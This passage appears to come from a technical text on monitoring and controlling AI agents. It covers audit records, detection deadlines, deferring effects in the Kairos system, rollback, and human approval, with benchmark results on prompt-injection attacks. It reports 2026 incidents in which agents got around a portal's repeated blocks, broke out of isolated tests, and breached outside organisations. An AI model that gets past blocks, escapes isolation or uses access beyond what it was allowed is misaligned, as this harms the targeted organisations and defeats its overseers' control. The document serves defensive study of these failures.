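P2's total, the set of revoked tools and Tether's labels are useful only if they are correct. If the assistant kept the daily total in its own memory, the model could miscalculate it, compaction could drop it, or a planted record could replace it. Authority labels make memories safer to use, but a guard still depends on the agent if it reads from memory the agent can edit. These records therefore have to be harness-owned state, which the agent cannot edit or summarise.

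The conversation is a poor place to record which approvals have been used, because a retry can start from an incomplete history. Suppose the user approves the builder's 400-euro payment, the money moves, and the harness crashes before it saves the result. When the agent resumes, its history contains an approval but no payment, so it may pay again. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which agents that replanned, retried, delegated or resumed after a crash could use one approval several times, each time with a freshly issued single-use token. To fix this, the token issuer kept a permanent count of how often the agent had used each approval.

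Undoing a mistake can also leave history in a place the harness doesn't check. The server that runs a model often caches its computations on earlier text. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a cache left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The harness therefore needs to record which cache belongs to which saved state.

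Existing logs often lack what a guard or auditor would need. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor for rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely contained approvals, so a rule such as "pay only after approval" would do little more than warn about every payment. They also had no timestamps, so nobody could check a daily cap like P2. General rules caught most of the attack chains, but they also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

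Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves, for example when a tool result enters the context, when compaction shortens the history, when the agent acts, or when someone rolls back a session. Each record contains the time, the component that acted, any approval used and how often the agent has used it, the labels and sources of the content before and after the move, and the checks the harness ran. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous record. If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record, so an auditor can detect the change.

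This design was tested on 240 scripted runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, including planted instructions, a user's constraint lost in compaction, and an approval reused after a rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
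| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, exact and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace did not record lasting approvals, so its checks flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. The exact checks on transfer records missed only cases where a summary paraphrased a constraint and lost its meaning. Removing the links between content and its sources reduced the share of faulty steps correctly identified from 98.3% to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields in the records, so these percentages show that the records contain the evidence for those faults but don't predict how many faults an operator would catch in live use.

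Time and storage are unlikely to prevent a system from keeping this history. Writing a record and running the exact checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes. Model-based checks take longer, and screenshots need far more storage.

The fingerprints make tampering evident but do not prevent it. Someone who controls the whole store could rewrite every record and recalculate the fingerprints without being detected, unless a copy of the original fingerprints exists elsewhere. One system that Shah and Kathrotia cite can publish fingerprints on a public ledger for this reason. For their own design, Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator does not rewrite the store. Their design also does not stop an attacker from flooding the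 harness with events or steering the agent onto a path that the harness does not log.

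## Whether detection comes before the harm

A monitor with complete and accurate records can still report a violation too late to prevent the damage. Its value as a safeguard depends on how quickly someone notices and acts, and on how long the effect stays reversible. Let $t_n$ be the time from the action until someone notices it, $t_a$ the further time until someone stops or reverses it, and $w$ the time for which that remains possible. A monitor can prevent lasting harm only if

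$$t_n + t_a < w .$$

Suppose the email assistant schedules a payment to the wrong account at 17:00, and the bank will send the money at 9:00 the next morning, so $w$ is 16 hours. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 chief information security officers, who said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. At that speed, a company would cancel the payment an hour before the bank sent it. If the assistant had made an instant transfer instead, the company would have noticed seven hours after the money left. The survey is only a rough guide to incidents with agents, since AI and other autonomous systems caused on average 28% of the incidents and people caused the rest.

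A guard doesn't face this deadline, because the operation waits for its verdict.

### Effects that can be undone, delayed or neither

*Kairos*, which runs the whole agent in a virtual machine, treats effects differently depending on how long they stay reversible. Changes to the user's files can be undone because *Kairos* first applies them to a temporary copy. An email or a payment can't be undone once it is sent, but it can usually be delayed, because the agent needs only a confirmation to continue.

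An agent that fetches a web page needs the page for its next step, so the system can't hold the request while the agent carries on. No one can recall the request once the other server has received it, either. *Kairos* therefore decides whether to allow such requests before they leave.

Reading someone else's data is also irreversible in practice. If a company's agent opens a file it should not, the company can delete its copy, but anyone who saw the contents will still know them.

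The same tool can produce effects of different kinds, as the scheduled and instant transfers show. A developer can sometimes lengthen $w$. If the harness waited 30 seconds before sending each email, a classifier that answers within a few seconds could stop a bad one, but a person who checks alerts every hour could not.

### How long detection took in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

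- **19 June, around 4–5am in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States):** The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review of past evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
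- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email in their daily check of that inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company took up to eight weeks to find the incident, then waited about four more weeks to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but now thinks it is better to share partial information early.

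No guard stopped the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal blocked it repeatedly, according to the Australian prime minister, but the agent got around the blocks. A monitor can act on repeated blocks without much judgement. Claude Code, for example, brings in a person after three in a row. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

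OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done but searched it late. By the time of the inquiry, it was using about 7,000 graphics processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Faster detection would probably not have kept the files private, because the agent had already read them, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Faster detection would have let Services Australia repair the portal up to 12 weeks earlier, before someone with worse intentions could find the same weakness. In November, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Mandatory reporting would shorten the delay between a company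 discovering an incident and telling the victim, but not the weeks before the company discovers it.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, raised the alarm about an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered through its monitoring on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

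Anthropic had a similar failure of isolation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Correct isolation would have kept the models away from real organisations even without monitoring. Without it, a monitor would have had to raise an alert and someone would have had to act before the package reached its first outside system.

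### Whether companies can trace what their agents did

OpenAI could find the Medicare incident two months later because it had kept records of its agents' runs. Many companies can't do the same. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, names the survey's publisher as Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches and benefits from such results. Respondents were also describing their own abilities, so 49% may well be too high.

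A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives some reason to distrust these self-assessments. In it, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 respondents, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026).

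Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, surveyed organisations about past failures and found that 40% had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, as had 46% in the financial sector (Help Net Security, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, 2026). One cause is that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under the engineers' own identities or access tokens, so an investigator may not be able to tell who acted.

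Sharing an identity also slows the response. If a company revokes an engineer's token to stop an agent, it may also disrupt other services that depend on the token. Organisations in the survey took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised credentials. Even if a monitor raised the alarm within a second, the agent could keep using the token for days unless someone stopped it another way.

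More monitoring isn't always an option either. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most common barrier.

### Holding effects until they are checked

Between deciding at once and detecting afterwards, a system can hold an effect while the agent continues, and decide when more evidence is available. Edit automata, described earlier, do this in theory, and *Kairos* does it for file changes and network requests. For each proposed effect $e_i$, it applies the operator's policy to $\sigma_{i-1}$, the record of everything that has crossed the virtual machine's boundary so far:

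$$
\delta(\sigma_{i-1},e_i)=
\begin{cases}
\text{refuse} & \text{if a rule forbids } e_i,\\
\text{release} & \text{if } e_i \text{ passes the checks on source and destination},\\
\text{defer} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

An effect passes the checks if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or an account number, came from a trusted source, and if its data may go to that destination. Suppose the email assistant takes the builder's account number from an invoice, which the policy does not list as trusted:

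1. *Kairos* defers the transfer. It holds the request at a proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply, so that the agent can continue.
2. The agent updates the user's list of paid bills. This change goes into the temporary copy of her files.
3. The agent proposes an email telling the builder that the money is on its way. That statement depends on the stand-in reply, so *Kairos* must decide on the transfer before the email can leave.
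4. A decision-maker, which can be a person or a language model, receives the user's task, the held effects, the source of each value and the record so far.
5. If the decision-maker approves, *Kairos* sends the transfer and saves the file change. Otherwise it discards both and tells the agent.

The decision-maker can release only what the policy deferred, and can't override a refusal by the policy.

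Waiting helps when an action looks harmless until its consequences appear. In the paper's example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide that tells it to install a small program. Legitimate guides do this too, so a guard that had to decide at installation could not reliably detect that the program was malicious. *Kairos* lets the agent install the program in the temporary copy. When the program runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, the policy blocks the request, and the decision-maker discards the program.

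The paper reports results on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo an attacker rewrites its instructions to get past the defence. A language model made all the deferred decisions.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, undefended → *Kairos* | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
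| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | not reported |

On AgentDojo, the deferred decisions increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. The CaMeL paper reports that its data-tracking system, described earlier, uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent. The checks themselves add only a millisecond or two per operation.

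These results are weaker evidence for the value of waiting than they seem. In the earlier test where *Kairos* refused every effect it would have deferred, attack success did not change measurably, so most of the security came from the policy. Task completion fell by half, but this test removed both the delay and the model that made the decisions, so it can't show whether the agent benefited from later evidence or just from the model's review. The paper also points out that none of the benchmarks contains an attack made up of individually legitimate steps, the case where waiting should help most.

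Holding effects has drawbacks that token counts don't measure. The agent continues as if the held action had succeeded, but later steps may need its real result. On AgentDyn, tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held effect and 62% when they continued past two or more. The prototype can hold only one group of related effects at a time, so another effect that needs holding forces an early decision on the first group.

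Facts can also change during the wait. If the user revokes access while an email is on hold, releasing the email would violate P3, even though it was permitted when the agent proposed it. A payment held past midnight counts towards a different day's cap under P2. A guard should therefore check such rules again at release. The guarantees in *Kairos* likewise apply to the order in which effects leave the system, which can differ from the order in which the agent proposed them.

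### Rollback and its gaps

If an action's effect wasn't held back, someone may still be able to reverse it. Developers can save snapshots of the system before risky commands, or define a compensating action for each tool. For a mistaken transfer, that action might be to ask the recipient to return the money, but the recipient can refuse. A correction email may limit the damage from the original email, but it doesn't undo it.

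Even on the user's own machine, undoing an action takes more than rewinding the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia note that removing a turn from the prompt reverses neither a file change nor a request that has already gone out. They cite work in which snapshots taken after the agent changed files or processes restored the machine's state where rewinding the conversation did not. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a complete rollback has to cover five things:

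- the environment, meaning the files and processes the agent changed;
- the text in the model's context;
- the stored history of the session, from which the harness could reload the abandoned steps;
- anything the agent wrote to persistent memory;
- the cached computations on the server that runs the model.

*Kairos* restores the files but not the agent's context, because it treats the agent as a black box. After a refusal, the context may still contain the stand-in reply for a payment that never happened. The notice to the agent has to correct this, so the agent's next action again depends on whether it follows a message in its context.

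The study mentioned earlier covered seven families of open models and found that a leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases (40%). Restoring a snapshot of the cache for each turn fixed the problem without clearing the whole cache. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state across turns, and less on servers that reuse a cache only when the text matches exactly. The 40% rate is therefore not an estimate for agents in general, but the study does show that an abandoned step can still influence a decision after the harness has deleted every visible trace of it.

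Agents that operate websites and desktop programs by clicking have fewer options. Shah and Kathrotia's comparison describes these agents' actions as often irreversible, so in the research it cites, the agents predict an action's outcome before taking it.

### Human approval as a guard

When the harness waits for a person's answer before it runs an operation, that person is the judge in a guard. A person can apply rules that nobody has written as code and use facts that aren't recorded anywhere. For example, the builder's client knows whether she has inspected the roof. Ray's limit on judges also applies to people, since it covers every way of deciding from given information. A reviewer who sees only `transfer(builder, 200)` and knows nothing else about the task can't outperform the best program with the same input. The user usually knows more than the prompt shows, but a colleague on the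 night shift may not.

The content of the prompt therefore matters. *Kairos* states the origin of each value in plain words, for example that an account number came from a particular file and not from the user's message. The paper's reason is that models tend to read a label such as "untrusted" as a verdict. A hurried person might well do the same.

Evidence suggests that people often don't review requests carefully. Users approve the great majority of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the paid testers described earlier refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. A good policy reduces the number of requests but may make the remaining ones more monotonous. In the AgentDojo runs without attacks, the *Kairos* policy released 83% of effects by itself, and a model approved all but one of the rest. A person in the model's place would have reviewed about one effect in six and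 found almost nothing to refuse. People learn to approve without reading when almost every request is safe.

Palo Alto Networks warns in its report that reviewers can also approve a change before anyone has inspected what it depends on. Only 37% of organisations in its survey enforced manual security reviews.

Companies are also requiring human approval less often. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. This may be sensible where the requests were routine and a guard has replaced the person, but the survey suggests that these conditions are often not met. About a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their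 two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control.

Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments* reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person's approval for the action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. By this report's definition, an approval is only as reliable as the person who gives it, a log entry prevents nothing, and an automatic block enforces the scope if every action passes through it.

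Approval also takes time, and the harness needs a default for when nobody answers. *Kairos* treats a failed or unreadable decision as a refusal, so a held payment is not sent. A system that alerts staff without pausing the agent instead lets it continue by default. Under the OpenAI procedure that eWeek described, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alarm was false before the company halts the process, and the agent can continue in the meantime.
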